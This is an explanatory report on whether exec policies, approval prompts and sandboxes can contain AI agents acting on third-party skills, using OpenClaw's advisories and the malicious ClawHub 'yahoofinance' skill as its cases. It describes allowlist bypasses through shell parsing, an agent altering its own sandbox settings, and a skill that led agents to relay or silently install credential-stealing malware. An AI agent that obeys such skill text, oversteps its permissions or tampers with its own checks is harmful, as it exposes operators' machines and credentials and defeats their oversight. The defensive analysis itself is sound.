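# Can sandboxes and command policies contain what an AI agent's skills lead it to do?

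## Skills, command policies and sandboxes: what each one controls

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Agents that can run system commands now edit files, send mail and manage online accounts for an operator, the person or organisation that runs them. Many load skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, for doing a certain kind of task. Anyone can write and publish a skill, and an agent that loads one can usually access the operator's files, passwords and network connection.

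Two kinds of safeguard are meant to protect the operator's machine from such a package. An exec policy is a set of rules for whether to allow a system command, refuse it or ask a person before it runs. A sandbox uses the operating system or a virtual machine to limit the files, network and processes a program can reach. Whether either safeguard can contain an agent that a skill has already led to do something harmful depends on where the safeguard acts and what information is available to it at that point.

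### From a sentence to a system command

A language model produces only text. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that turns this text into action. A program called the runtime waits for an event, such as a message from the user. It then builds a prompt from the agent's standing instructions, its memory, the chat so far, and descriptions of the available tools and skills. A tool is a function with defined arguments, such as one that writes a file or runs a shell command. The runtime parses the model's structured answer. If the answer contains a tool call, the runtime executes it, appends the result to the messages, and sends them back to the model for the next step. The loop stops at a step limit, or earlier if the model signals that it has finished.

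The operator's request, the skill's instructions and the contents of any web page the agent opened all go into that one list. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts skills, which have no second channel, with database software, which can send a query and the values that fill it through separate channels so that a value never turns into a command.

A skill is a folder that must contain one file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a description and continues with free-form instructions. The folder can also include scripts, reference documents and templates. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025 and published it as an open standard that December. Li and colleagues report that several dozen products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and OpenAI Codex.

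Agent Skills' *Specification* describes how an agent loads skills in three stages. At startup, the agent loads only each installed skill's name and description, about 100 tokens (word fragments) per skill. When a request seems to match a description, the agent reads that skill's full instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens. It uses scripts and other files only when the task requires them. This lets an agent have many skills installed without filling up the limited amount of text a model can process at once.

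The model decides whether to load a skill. *SkillGuard* (2026), a proposal for manifests (files in which a skill declares the permissions it needs), describes the usual arrangement, in which the host lists the skills in the prompt and the model picks from them. It describes loading as often "prompt-driven rather than enforced by a dedicated runtime loader", so there is often no mechanism at this stage to block a skill the model picks.

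People accept this because skills help. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which curated skills raised agents' pass rates by 16.2 percentage points on average, while skills the agents wrote themselves lowered the rates slightly.

### One request and four checks

One harmless example is the skill for filling in PDF forms described in Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025). Suppose an operator has installed the skill and asks the agent to list the fields in a tax form.

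The earliest check on a skill is a registry scan, which happens before the operator sees the skill, if it happens at all. The scanner examines a package when its publisher uploads it to a marketplace or at some time afterwards. It can read the instructions and the source code of every script, but it has no access to the operator's request, the operator's machine, or anything the skill will download later. Operators can't assume that a scan happened, because Li and colleagues found that the major community marketplaces do not require a security review.

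When the request arrives, the model matches it to the skill's description and uses a shell tool to read SKILL.md, then a second file about forms. Next it makes a call to run a Python script that came with the skill, which is the step where the exec policy matters most. The runtime compares the command with the policy's rules, which may take the form of an allowlist that permits listed commands and refuses all others or refers them to a person. The rules apply only to the text of the command, which names Python, the script and the PDF, and not to the code inside the script.

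If the rules require approval for a command, the runtime shows an approval prompt, which asks a person or a reviewing model to accept the action before it runs. Unlike the rules, a person can take into account what the operator wanted. Someone who asked for a list of form fields might well object to a command that contacts an unfamiliar server. But the prompt shows the command, and a command that only starts a script looks the same whatever the script does.

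The model can run the script without loading either the script or the PDF into its context. Anthropic presents this as an advantage, and it is one for speed and consistency. But only the script's output comes back to the model, so at the moment of approval, quite possibly nobody on the operator's side has read the code, including the agent proposing to run it.

Once the script starts, the sandbox limits operations such as opening files, launching other programs and connecting to the network. Products use different operating-system features to do this, but the limits apply to what the process does, however innocent the command looked. If the sandbox exposes only the tax form, the script can't read the operator's passwords. But the sandbox doesn't distinguish between reading the form to list its fields and reading it to send to a stranger, because both begin with the same file access. Blocking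 egress, the network traffic leaving the sandbox, would stop the stranger from receiving the form over the network. If the job needs some network access, though, the script can send the wrong data to a permitted destination as easily as the right data.

At no point on this path does a single check have the request, the code and the effects in front of it together.

### Whose authority the script uses

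The PDF skill in the example had no rights of its own. Its script ran with operator privilege, which covers everything the operator's account and credentials allow on the machine and in connected services. Skill privilege would be a smaller set of rights belonging to that one skill, in this case permission to read one PDF. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) stress that installing a skill adds no privileges to the session. It lets the skill's author direct how the session's existing privileges are used.

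Li and colleagues define $A$ as all the actions available to the agent and $D$ as the actions a skill declares in its description and optional fields. The operator approves the skill based on $D$, but the approval covers all of $A$, so the actions in $A \setminus D$ remain available to the skill in every later session. The approval is also tied to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version, so it carries over when the contents change. How much harm this permits depends on the deployment. Anthropic's hosted interface runs the skill inside a sandbox, while Claude Code, its coding agent, runs the same skill with full local privileges unless the operator turns on the isolation modes the agent now offers.

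A skill's author can list "allowed tools", which the Agent Skills specification defines as tools pre-approved to run. Despite its name, the list loosens control in at least one major agent, according to Pandey and colleagues, because it removes confirmation prompts for the named tools and leaves every other tool callable. Among 6,061 marketplace listings with readable headers, they found 770 that declared anything, and 59% of those understated what their packages could do.

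*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term ambient authority for authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". File permissions on Unix systems work this way. When a program asks to open a file, the system checks which account the program runs under, and the program doesn't specify which right it is using. The alternative is a capability, a specific right to a specific resource that a program must hold and present to use that resource.

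*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the classic accident with ambient authority, which happened at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler there had permission to write in its own system directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The compiler had permission to write to that file even though the user didn't, and it had no way to specify that this write should use the user's permissions instead of its own. Hardy's remedy was to have the user give the compiler a capability for the output file, which both identifies the file and grants the right to write to it.

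An agent with a skill is in much the same position as Hardy's compiler. The skill supplies the name of a file or a server, and the agent acts on it with the operator's authority. The agent's position is arguably worse, because the compiler followed fixed code.

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, that every program and user should work with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. Its main reason is that this "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", so the principle is useful even when no one is attacking the system.

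The rule is hard to apply to agents because nobody knows in advance exactly what the job requires. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) gives the example of an agent that must draft a report from approved records. The agent could work locally or send the records to an outside analysis service. Privileges limited to what the second plan needs are still excessive, because the agent could draft the report without disclosing the records.

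A limit on privilege also needs something to enforce it. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, written for the US Air Force, described a reference monitor, a check on every access a program makes to data, devices or other programs. It has to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof, since a check that the checked program can alter protects nothing.
- It must always be invoked. Any program that skips the check becomes part of the security machinery and needs the same scrutiny.
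- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing, or nobody can know that it works.

Anderson then judged a commercial operating system of the day by this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but the system turned this protection off while most of its supervisor program was running. The supervisor and its supporting software contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

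The safeguards around agents vary in how well they do on the same test. A language model that checks its own tool calls fails because the text it reads can change its decisions. An exec policy can check every command that the runtime issues, but once an approved script is running, its file and network operations don't necessarily go through the policy. A sandbox covers those operations, but it usually relies on an operating system much larger than the one Anderson thought too big. Tampering is also a concern because, in all four agents that Pirch and colleagues tested, including the popular open-source agent OpenClaw, the code enforcing file access ran at the same privilege level as the code processing untrusted input.

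### Four sources of harm

A skill-driven action is one the agent chooses because of a skill's text or script. These actions go wrong for different reasons, which need different remedies.

A skill's publisher may be malicious. Jiang and colleagues report that in the ClawHavoc campaign, nearly 1,200 malicious skills got into a major marketplace and stole access keys, browser credentials and cryptocurrency wallets. Registry scans are best suited to this case, because the skill often contains harmful content that a scan can find.

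A skill may also change after someone has reviewed it. Its author can turn malicious, or an attacker can take over the author's account, and the altered version keeps the approval operators gave the old one. A skill can even become harmful without any change to its own files, if a script relies on an outside software package without fixing its version and an attacker later publishes a harmful version of that package. Li and colleagues point out that this malicious code does not yet exist at review time. Withdrawing a bad skill also has limits. They cite a campaign in July 2026 in which the hosting platforms removed the offending entries within twelve hours of notification, but copies remained on the machines of people who had already installed them.

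Some honest skills also have far more access than they need. Pandey and colleagues examined 6,309 listings from the middle of two marketplaces' popularity ranges. Half showed evidence that they could run shell commands and 13% that they could reach credentials, while about one in twenty were judged malicious or suspicious. The capability figures are inferred from the packages and don't measure actual damage, and the sample does not give rates for whole marketplaces. Still, the results suggest that even a perfect detector of bad intent would leave most of the exposure in place. *SkillScope* (2026) adds that a legitimate skill may take actions that are reasonable for one request but unnecessary for another.

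Finally, the agent may go beyond the skill's text. According to Pirch and colleagues, a skill does not fix a sequence of actions. The model picks tools as it goes, and the same skill can lead to different calls depending on the model, the task and the rest of the context, which may include hostile material. Li and colleagues cite a survey in which 17,822 of 142,836 published skills referred the agent to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Even a careful review of such a skill cannot show what the agent will do with it.

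### Containment and persuasion

Containment means a limit on the damage an agent can do once something has persuaded it to act harmfully. That limit can't depend on the model's good sense, so to find it we assume the model will attempt any call it can express, and ask which files it could still change, what data it could still send out and which accounts it could still use.

Preventing persuasion is a separate job, which includes training models to resist prompt injection (text that an agent reads and wrongly treats as an instruction), filtering what they read, and scanning skills before anyone installs them. Skills make this job unusually hard because they consist of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow. To pick out the illegitimate ones, a filter would need a precise account of what the skill is for, and a short description by the skill's author is a poor substitute.

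Wei and Xiong conclude that the gap has to be closed in the authorisation layer rather than by making models harder to fool. Their argument has considerable merit, but their paper specifies such a layer without measuring one in operation. Its guarantee that checks on actions are sound also assumes an accurate account of each operation's effects, which is missing for a script that nobody has read. Limits on what an agent may do also tend to be loose. An agent that handles an operator's mail must be able to send mail, and within that permission, protection still depends on the model's judgement.

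Of the four checks, a registry scan is a form of prevention and a sandbox is a form of containment. An exec policy also provides containment to the extent that it refuses commands outright. Approval prompts are harder to classify because they contain a persuaded agent only as long as the reviewer isn't persuaded too, and a tired person or a second model reading the same skill may be.

The distinction affects how to read test results. Researchers often report an attack success rate, the share of test attacks in which the agent carried out the harmful action. If a model declines nine attacks in ten, the rate is 10%, but the attack that succeeds may still have full access to the operator's account.

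## OpenClaw's command approvals and their advisory record

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers. It connects a language model to the machine's shell, files and browser, and to about fifteen messaging services, so people can send a request from a phone and have the agent run commands on their computer. It is a good test of how well command rules can contain an agent, because it has a detailed exec policy and researchers have published hundreds of advisories about its flaws.

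The software came out in November 2025 as Clawdbot, became Moltbot in January 2026 after a trademark dispute, and was renamed OpenClaw on 29 January. Within weeks it had more than 200,000 stars on GitHub. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February. At that time, Fort wrote in *AISLE Becomes the #1 Source for OpenClaw Security Disclosures*, a security vendor's blog post, that millions of people were running OpenClaw and very few were auditing it.

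A central process called the gateway receives messages and passes on the agent's requests. Shell commands run on a host, which can be the gateway's machine or another device the operator has paired with it (a "node"). The exec policy applies on whichever host runs the command.

### What the settings do

OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, the official documentation, describes three main settings:

- `security` fixes which commands are eligible to run. The value `deny` blocks every command on the host, `allowlist` permits only commands that match a list, and `full` requires no match.
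- `ask` fixes when OpenClaw shows an approval prompt, which can be never (`off`), when a command misses the list (`on-miss`) or every time (`always`).
- `askFallback` covers the case where a prompt is due but nobody can answer it, or nobody answers in time. With `deny` the command doesn't run. With `allowlist` it runs only if it matches the list, which matters mostly for operators who have chosen to approve every command. With `full` the fallback adds no limit of its own, though the allowlist still applies.

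Operators can also pick one of the five ready-made combinations listed in OpenClaw's *Permission modes*, which are `deny`, `allowlist`, `ask`, `auto` and `full`. The `allowlist` mode silently refuses commands that aren't on the list, while `ask` refers them to a person and `auto` sends them to a reviewing model first.

An allowlist entry names a program by its location on disk or by its bare name. A bare name matches only if the shell finds the program in its standard search folders, so a file of the same name elsewhere doesn't qualify. If a command chains several programs, each must match. An entry covers every use of the program unless the operator adds a pattern for the arguments, so listing Python without one permits any Python script.

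OpenClaw keeps its policy in two places. The agent's configuration requests a level of access, and an approvals document on the host sets that machine's limits. The July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* gives the rule in its simplest form. The stricter of the two applies, and a field missing from the approvals document takes its value from the configuration. If the configuration asks for `full` and the host's document has `allowlist`, the agent gets `allowlist`. The current version makes an exception by letting a gateway session skip the host's approval check if an operator has given that session full permission.

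Under the current defaults, the exec policy restricts nothing on the host. `security` is `full` and `ask` is `off`, so every command runs without a prompt. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* calls this "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". (For commands that OpenClaw sends to a sandbox, the default is `deny`.)

OpenClaw's defaults have changed considerably within a few months. In March 2026, OSV's *GHSA-7f4q-9rqh-x36p* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, still listed `deny` as the default. The release notes for version 2026.4.2 then announced the no-prompt default, which OpenClaw nicknames "YOLO mode". The same month, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* listed `full` as the host's fallback as well. By July, an omitted fallback meant `deny`. Advice about "OpenClaw's default" is therefore of little use without a version number, and an operator who wants the allowlist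 has to turn it on.

### Three commands under the cautious preset

OpenClaw ships a preset called `cautious`, which sets `security` to `allowlist`, `ask` to `on-miss` and `askFallback` to `deny`. Suppose an operator applies it and puts only a text-search tool on the allowlist. The operator has also installed the PDF skill from the earlier example, with its Python script.

The agent first searches a folder of tax documents for a phrase. The search tool is on the list, so the command runs without prompting the operator.

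Next the skill's instructions lead the agent to run the script. Python isn't on the list, so OpenClaw shows a prompt with the command, its arguments, the working folder and the program's location. The operator can allow the command once, allow it always or deny it. If the operator allows it, OpenClaw ties the approval to those exact arguments and that folder, and tries to tie it to the script's contents. If the script changes between approval and launch, OpenClaw refuses to run it. It also refuses if it can't identify the single file that a command of this kind will execute. This is a sensible precaution against a swapped file, but it guarantees only that the script is the one the operator approved, whether or not the operator read it.

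In the third case, the same script runs while the operator is asleep and no approval app is connected. OpenClaw can't show the prompt to anyone, so it applies the fallback and the command doesn't run. Scheduled jobs on the gateway work similarly, and the job's error message shows which setting to change.

| Policy | Listed program | Unlisted program, operator reachable | Unlisted program, nobody reachable |
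|---|---|---|---|
| `cautious` preset | Runs | Waits for an answer | Refused |
| `allowlist` mode | Runs | Refused | Refused |
| Current default | Runs | Runs | Runs |

It is easy to write code that mishandles an approval prompt nobody answers. OpenClaw has an optional check, `strictInlineEval`, that requires approval for code typed directly into a command instead of stored in a file. According to OpenClaw's release notes, before version 2026.4.7 such a command could run automatically after its prompt timed out.

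### Programs that skills add to the list

A skill often needs programs that the operator hasn't put on the allowlist. OpenClaw's `autoAllowSkills` setting treats the programs that known skills refer to as if they were on it. The gateway collects the programs' names from the skills and supplies them to the paired devices. The setting is off by default. OpenClaw's April documentation describes it as an "implicit convenience allowlist" for environments where the operator trusts both the gateway and the device, and advises anyone who wants strict control to leave it off.

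That advice is right, particularly for people who install skills written by strangers. With the setting on, a skill's author helps write the policy meant to restrain it. The operator who approved the skill may not know which programs that approval also allowed. The skill format's "allowed tools" field raises the same problem.

The setting also had a flaw: according to GitLab's *GHSA-7ff8-xjh3-mgh6* (2026), affected versions compared only the program's name, so a different program with the same name in another folder counted as the skill's program and ran without a prompt. OpenClaw had the same problem with hand-written lists on macOS, where a bare name could match the wrong file. Its developers first fixed this by accepting only full paths, and later allowed bare names again under the narrower rule described above.

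### The record from January to April 2026

In *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026) of Texas A&M University sorted 470 security advisories from 31 January to 15 April by the part of the system each affected. An advisory is a public notice of a flaw, usually with the affected versions and the fix. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit, 150 more followed in the second half of February, and the remaining 247 came in March and April.

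The exec policy accounts for 77 of them, or 16%. In a February count it accounted for 46 of 190, or 24%, the largest share of any part. The gateway's network interface, with 121 advisories, and the connections to messaging services, with 119, now have more. The interface between the agent's decisions and its tools has 69, the container that can serve as a sandbox has 39, and the distribution of plugins and skills has 28. Some passages of the paper still use the February figures for other parts of the system.

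The advisories cover only flaws that someone found and reported, and OpenClaw's sudden fame led many people to look for them. A less popular agent with a shorter record might be no safer. The counts also don't show how often anyone exploited a flaw, and many of the flaws require particular settings. Most of the exec-policy bypasses that Suwansathit and colleagues examine matter only to operators who turned on the allowlist, since under `deny` no command runs and under `full` there is nothing to bypass.

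What makes the 77 more interesting than their number is that so many have the same cause.

### Command text and what the shell makes of it

Before a shell starts a program, it joins broken lines, fills in variables, expands wildcards into file names and runs commands nested inside other commands. The program then interprets its arguments by its own rules. OpenClaw's allowlist checked the command's text before any of this happened, on the premise that the text was enough to identify what would run. Suwansathit and colleagues trace three bypasses to that premise. OpenClaw patched them between 22 and 24 February.

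One flaw arose because OpenClaw's parser and the shell interpreted a certain kind of line break inside quotation marks differently. The shell deletes the line break and joins the text on either side, so the parser could miss a nested command that the shell then ran. Since the fix, OpenClaw treats any command containing such a line break as impossible to analyse, and the command no longer passes the allowlist.

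Another flaw involved BusyBox, a single program that contains many smaller ones, including a shell, and chooses which to run by the first word after its name. When an operator chose "always allow" for a command that used BusyBox's shell, OpenClaw saved a permission for BusyBox as a whole, which then covered any other command sent through that shell. The developers wrote a new module that looks for the program BusyBox is being used to run. If the module can't identify one safely, OpenClaw saves no permission.

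In the last of the three, OpenClaw's rule blocked a dangerous option of a sorting program only when the option's name was written in full. Many Unix programs also accept unambiguous abbreviations of option names, so the shortened form passed the check and had the same effect. OpenClaw now expands abbreviations before checking them and rejects unknown or ambiguous options.

All three repairs fail closed: if the check can't interpret a command, the command doesn't get through. The old code for options let through anything it didn't recognise. Failing closed is a much better basis for a policy than a longer list of known tricks, because it doesn't depend on the developers having thought of everything. But it also leads to refused commands and extra prompts, some of them for ordinary work.

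Suwansathit and colleagues recommend that OpenClaw either model what the shell will do with a command or stop using a shell for allowlisted commands and pass the program and its arguments directly to the operating system. The second option removes a layer of interpretation, which would solve the line-break problem. It would help less with the other two, because BusyBox picks its tool and the sorting program expands its abbreviations after the shell has finished.

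GitLab's list of advisories includes two more cases of the same mismatch. One concerns OpenClaw's "safe" programs, a few simple text filters that can run without an allowlist entry because they are supposed to process only the text fed to them. OpenClaw checked their arguments before the shell expanded wildcards and variables, so a filter could end up reading files from the disk. OpenClaw now passes those arguments as literal text. The other advisory concerns Windows, whose command interpreter has different rules that the check didn't model.

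The February repairs didn't fix every flaw in command approvals. OSV's *CVE-2026-41380* (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in version 2026.3.28, in which "always allow" again saved a permission for an outer program instead of the one it launched. OSV's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* explains that, until version 2026.4.2, an approved command could run with environment settings (values that change how a program behaves) that the approval didn't cover. The security firm Trail of Bits later audited OpenClaw and confirmed 24 flaws, two of high severity and none critical. According to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), one recurring problem was that the software did something different from what a check had examined. OpenClaw has fixed all the actionable findings.

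### OpenClaw's reply

In the post *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, OpenClaw accepts the central criticism that string matching isn't enough. Its approval code now looks inside common wrapper commands, in which one shell command carries another as text, so these wrappers no longer hide programs that aren't on the allowlist. The approval prompt can also highlight the programs found inside a wrapper, to help a person notice a deletion command buried in the middle. For PowerShell, the main Windows scripting shell, OpenClaw refuses command forms it doesn't recognize.

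The developers turn past advisories into search rules for their own source code, which run automatically on proposed changes. When the post appeared they had 148 rules, each based on an advisory, a report or a review finding. The rules are meant to catch the same mistake if someone reintroduces it and, more ambitiously, to catch similar ones. This is good engineering practice, and it suits a project where the same error kept reappearing in different files. It will help less with a new kind of mismatch. The three February flaws had one cause but looked nothing alike in the code, so a rule written for one would probably have missed the others.

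According to the post, "Prompts arrive faster than anyone can read them", and after a few minutes this prompt fatigue leads users to switch to the no-prompt mode so that they can get on with their work. By then users have learned to click without reading, which may be worse than having no prompts, since each command will be recorded as approved by a person. The post gives no measurements, but the change of default in April suggests that the maintainers considered constant prompting unworkable for ordinary users.

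OpenClaw is trying to reduce the number of approval prompts and improve the ones that remain. A fixed list can't account for whether a command fits the task, and according to the post, users care about the question "did I want this to happen?" The project is experimenting with approvals that take context into account, and for some users it lets a reviewing model decide. It also sends prompts to Slack, Telegram and other chat services, so users can answer them more easily from a phone, though the prompts aren't necessarily easier to judge.

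"Always allow" is the older remedy for prompt fatigue. A broad saved permission spares the operator many prompts, but it may cover commands the operator never considered. OpenClaw has been narrowing these permissions. Since version 2026.8.1, a new permission covers only the same command with the same arguments in the same folder, and the upgrade disables older saved entries that lack the folder restriction. This prevents most unintended uses, but even a small change to a file name in the command brings the prompt back.

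OpenClaw's broadest reply is its trust model, which assumes one trust boundary per gateway. Everyone who can message an agent shares its authority, so people who don't trust one another need separate gateways, preferably on separate machines. Within that boundary, OpenClaw describes exec approvals as "guardrails for operator intent", and it tells operators to use sandboxes and separate hosts where they need strong isolation. It closes reports of prompt injection as needing no action unless they also show a bypass of a policy, a login or a sandbox.

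This position is candid and reasonable for users who share a gateway, but it fits skills badly. An early-2026 copy of OpenClaw's security policy gives an installed plugin the same trust as local code on the gateway's machine. Suwansathit and colleagues found that no sandbox separates a loaded skill from the command path and that OpenClaw installed skills without checking a signature. A skill's author is therefore inside the trust boundary, along with the operator's own team, although the operator may know nothing about that person. The trust model also advises operators to assume that the AI model can be manipulated and to limit the damage in advance. That advice is hard to reconcile with a default that lets a manipulated model run any command on the host.

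### Where better parsing stops helping

Better parsing can fix the cases in which OpenClaw mistook one command for another, including the hidden nested command, the program inside BusyBox, the abbreviated option and the wildcard that turned into a file name. In each case, a sufficiently careful program could find the right answer or refuse to guess. These repairs are worth making even if a skill has persuaded the agent to do harm, because a working allowlist in `allowlist` mode still refuses any program the operator never listed. Suwansathit and colleagues therefore overstate the problem when they write that a successful prompt injection can make the policy irrelevant.

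Other weaknesses concern who can change the policy or answer its prompts. Suwansathit and colleagues describe a chain of flaws that began with an agent tool that would connect to any gateway address it received. The connection could expose the gateway's access token, and anyone with the token could rewrite the list of approved programs. Better command parsing would not have helped, because the commands that followed would already have been on the list. OpenClaw fixed this by restricting the addresses and by removing policy changes from the route that carries ordinary commands.

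The agent could also change settings that it should not have controlled. OSV's *GHSA-7jm2-g593-4qrc* explains that the guard on the agent's configuration tool failed to cover several of them, including the sandbox policy. OpenClaw extended the list of forbidden changes in version 2026.4.20. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* reports that version 2026.4.23 replaced that list with a short list of permitted changes and refused everything else, because the model "is not a trusted principal". OpenClaw thus took two attempts to meet Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof. The guard matters most where the operator has also restricted commands, because an agent that can run any command has other ways to alter files belonging to the operator's account.

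An agent that can control the screen could in principle approve its own requests by clicking the prompt, so on macOS OpenClaw keeps approval panels out of the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's native mouse and keyboard input while a request is waiting. The documentation warns that browser automation and other tools on the same machine can get around these protections.

A command can still do harm when OpenClaw parses it correctly and the policy permits it. OpenClaw's *Policy as code* says that its tool policy "filters by name, not side effects", so an operator who forbids the file-writing tool but allows shell commands hasn't made the agent read-only. An allowlist of programs has the same limit. Git, a version-control program in the documentation's sample list, can copy a project to the team's server or to someone else's, and an entry that lists Git by its file path permits both.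 If a skill has convinced the agent that the second server is a backup, the policy won't stop the agent from copying the project there. The gap between what the policy checks and what a command does is even wider for a script like the one in the PDF skill.

Some of the agent's actions never go through the exec policy. In OpenClaw, the agent can read a file or fetch a web page inside its own process, without a shell command. The agent might also use a listed search tool legitimately to retrieve the contents of a private document, then put them in a message. The exec policy would have checked only the harmless search. A skill can also avoid agent commands entirely by having the agent persuade the operator to install something by hand, as one malicious skill in the same study did.

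An operator can narrow these gaps by restricting arguments as well as programs, for instance to one script or one destination. That works well for jobs that repeat exactly. When an operator permanently approves a command in a scheduled job, OpenClaw ties the permission to that job, command, folder and environment, and asks again if the command differs by a single byte. But skills are mostly useful for work where file names and arguments vary from one request to the next. Rules tight enough to exclude a harmful variation will also interrupt many harmless ones, so the operator has to answer more of the prompts that led people to use the no-prompt mode.

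## The fake finance skill on ClawHub

By the start of February 2026, a skill named `yahoofinance` was available on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace for skills. It was supposed to retrieve stock data but couldn't. Its SKILL.md file listed an extra component as required, with instructions for installing it on Windows and macOS. The component was malware that stole passwords and other credentials. In the reconstruction by Suwansathit and colleagues, the agent loads the file and relays the instructions as a normal setup step, and the operator, who trusts the agent, installs the component by hand. The researchers don't identify anyone who fell for the attack.

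Many similar skills appeared within days. OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) lists 386 malicious skills from seven accounts, including 16 from the publisher of `yahoofinance`. Another account published 354, including at least 26 copies of a Yahoo Finance skill that together had more than 1,000 downloads. Many of the harmful instructions were in plain text in a skill's first paragraph, but OpenSourceMalware found no evidence that ClawHub scanned its listings at the time.

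### Where the malware ran

Suwansathit and colleagues give two accounts of what happened. In their abstract, they write that the skill executed a dropper, a program that fetches and starts other malware, "entirely within the LLM context". In their detailed account, they write that the operator ran the command, "outside of any OpenClaw exec policy enforcement".

The detailed account must be the right one, because a model's context is text and no program can run in it. Once in the context, the skill's text was enough to persuade the agent to pass on a harmful instruction. The malware then ran on the operator's machine because the operator started it.

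With this skill, OpenClaw had no command to check, so better parsing would not have helped. Even an agent with `security` set to `deny` could have sent the same message to its operator. The abstract also describes the skill as bypassing the exec policy, which makes the case sound like the BusyBox flaw, but there OpenClaw checked a command and got the wrong result.

### What each check could have caught

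The registry scan had the best chance of catching the attack, because the instruction was in the published file. But an ordinary malware scan would probably have missed it, because the skill itself contained no harmful program. The Windows malware was in an encrypted archive on another site, and the macOS instructions were on a text-sharing page.

VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection* (2026) describes a test of one of the sibling Yahoo Finance skills. VirusTotal checks files with dozens of antivirus engines, and none of them flagged the skill. VirusTotal's Code Insight, which uses a language model to read the whole package, did flag it, because the skill required people to download and run code from an untrusted source.

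Reading the instructions is clearly the better method here, but the scanner still has trouble determining whether this component matches the skill's description, because honest skills also include installation instructions. The answer can also change after the scan. Unit 42, the threat research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that text-sharing pages let attackers replace the malware without editing the published skill.

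If the operator ran the installer, the exec policy and its approval prompts played no part in the attack. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (Taneja and Weber, 2026) calls this blind spot of command gates "harm that never becomes an action", meaning an action by the agent. The operator would still have made a decision much like an approval, but on the agent's word that the step was necessary, and so would have been carrying out the agent's plan instead of checking it.

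A sandbox around the agent doesn't cover a terminal that the operator opens outside it, so it wouldn't have limited the damage either unless the operator had also installed the component inside the sandbox. Blocking the agent's network access wouldn't have stopped the instruction from reaching the operator, because the agent could still show it in a local chat window.

At this point the operator's computer had better information than any of the four checks, because it had the malware itself. Sixteen antivirus engines recognised the final macOS program from the sibling skill. In closely related skills, the security firm Trend Micro found that macOS's security check rejected the malware. Operators who went ahead anyway saw a fake password box, then a request for permission to control Finder, the Mac's file manager. Some OpenClaw users might already have granted that permission for legitimate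 reasons.

Operators may not notice that something is wrong. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) had 303 people do realistic tasks with agents that the researchers had compromised, in nine scenarios that included choosing a job candidate and managing email. Only 8.6% of participants noticed the attack and 2.7% identified it correctly, although 75.3% had said they were confident of perceiving AI risks. Technical experts did worse in some scenarios. The researchers suggest that people who delegate a task switch from asking "Is this safe?" to asking "Is this done?"

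These figures don't translate directly into an infection rate for `yahoofinance`, because a request to install a program is easier to notice than a hidden bias in an agent's choice of candidate. But the study weakens the assumption that a person is a dependable last check. It also found that security warnings often increased trust in the agent, apparently because people took them as a sign of openness. The warnings that worked interrupted the task and made it easy to verify the agent's claim.

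### When the agent runs the installer

An agent will sometimes install a fake component without the operator's help. Trend Micro studied 39 skills that demanded a component similar to this one and found that the outcome depended on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the trick and stopped. With GPT-4o, a much older model, OpenClaw either installed the component silently or kept asking the user to install it.

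A silent installation is a skill-driven action, so the exec policy applies to it. A working allowlist could stop the installer without recognising the malware or decoding a disguised command, but the default of running commands without a prompt would let it run. A sandbox would limit the malware to stealing the files and credentials available inside it.

The same sentence in a SKILL.md file can therefore lead to an action that the policy blocks or one that never reaches the policy. Blocking an action may even lead the agent to try one that bypasses the policy. If OpenClaw refuses to run the installer, a persuaded agent can tell the operator that the automatic setup failed and ask them to install it manually. An operator who has just watched a tool fail for technical reasons may well find this plausible. To reduce the risk, OpenClaw should itself show the operator what the agent tried to run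 and why it was blocked.

### Below, beside and above the model's reasoning

Suwansathit and colleagues sort failures by where they occur relative to the model's reasoning. A policy bypass is "below" it, because the flaw is in the code that enforces limits on the model's calls. A malicious skill is "beside" it, because it uses the operator's trust to add harmful capabilities before any policy applies. Prompt injection is "above" both, because it changes the material the model uses to decide what to do.

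The first category holds up well. The BusyBox flaw would exist whatever the model intended, and OpenClaw could repair it without touching the model.

The line between "beside" and "above" is much less clear. One of the injection flaws in the study let a Slack channel's description into the agent's standing instructions. The finance skill also worked by giving the model text to read, and it added no capability to the agent. The mechanism was the same, but the operator had installed the skill for the agent to follow, whereas nobody had authorized the channel description as a source of instructions.

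The word "beside" does fit other flaws that the study lists under skills and plugins. One let a plugin write outside its folder during installation, and another involved unsafe loading of plugin code. Neither depended on misleading the model. The category therefore includes both code that bypasses the model's reasoning and instructions that influence it, and the two need different fixes.

The scheme also leaves out the last step of the finance attack, which depended on the operator's reasoning. Asking who performs the harmful act, and where, is a more useful way to determine whether an exec policy or a sandbox applies.

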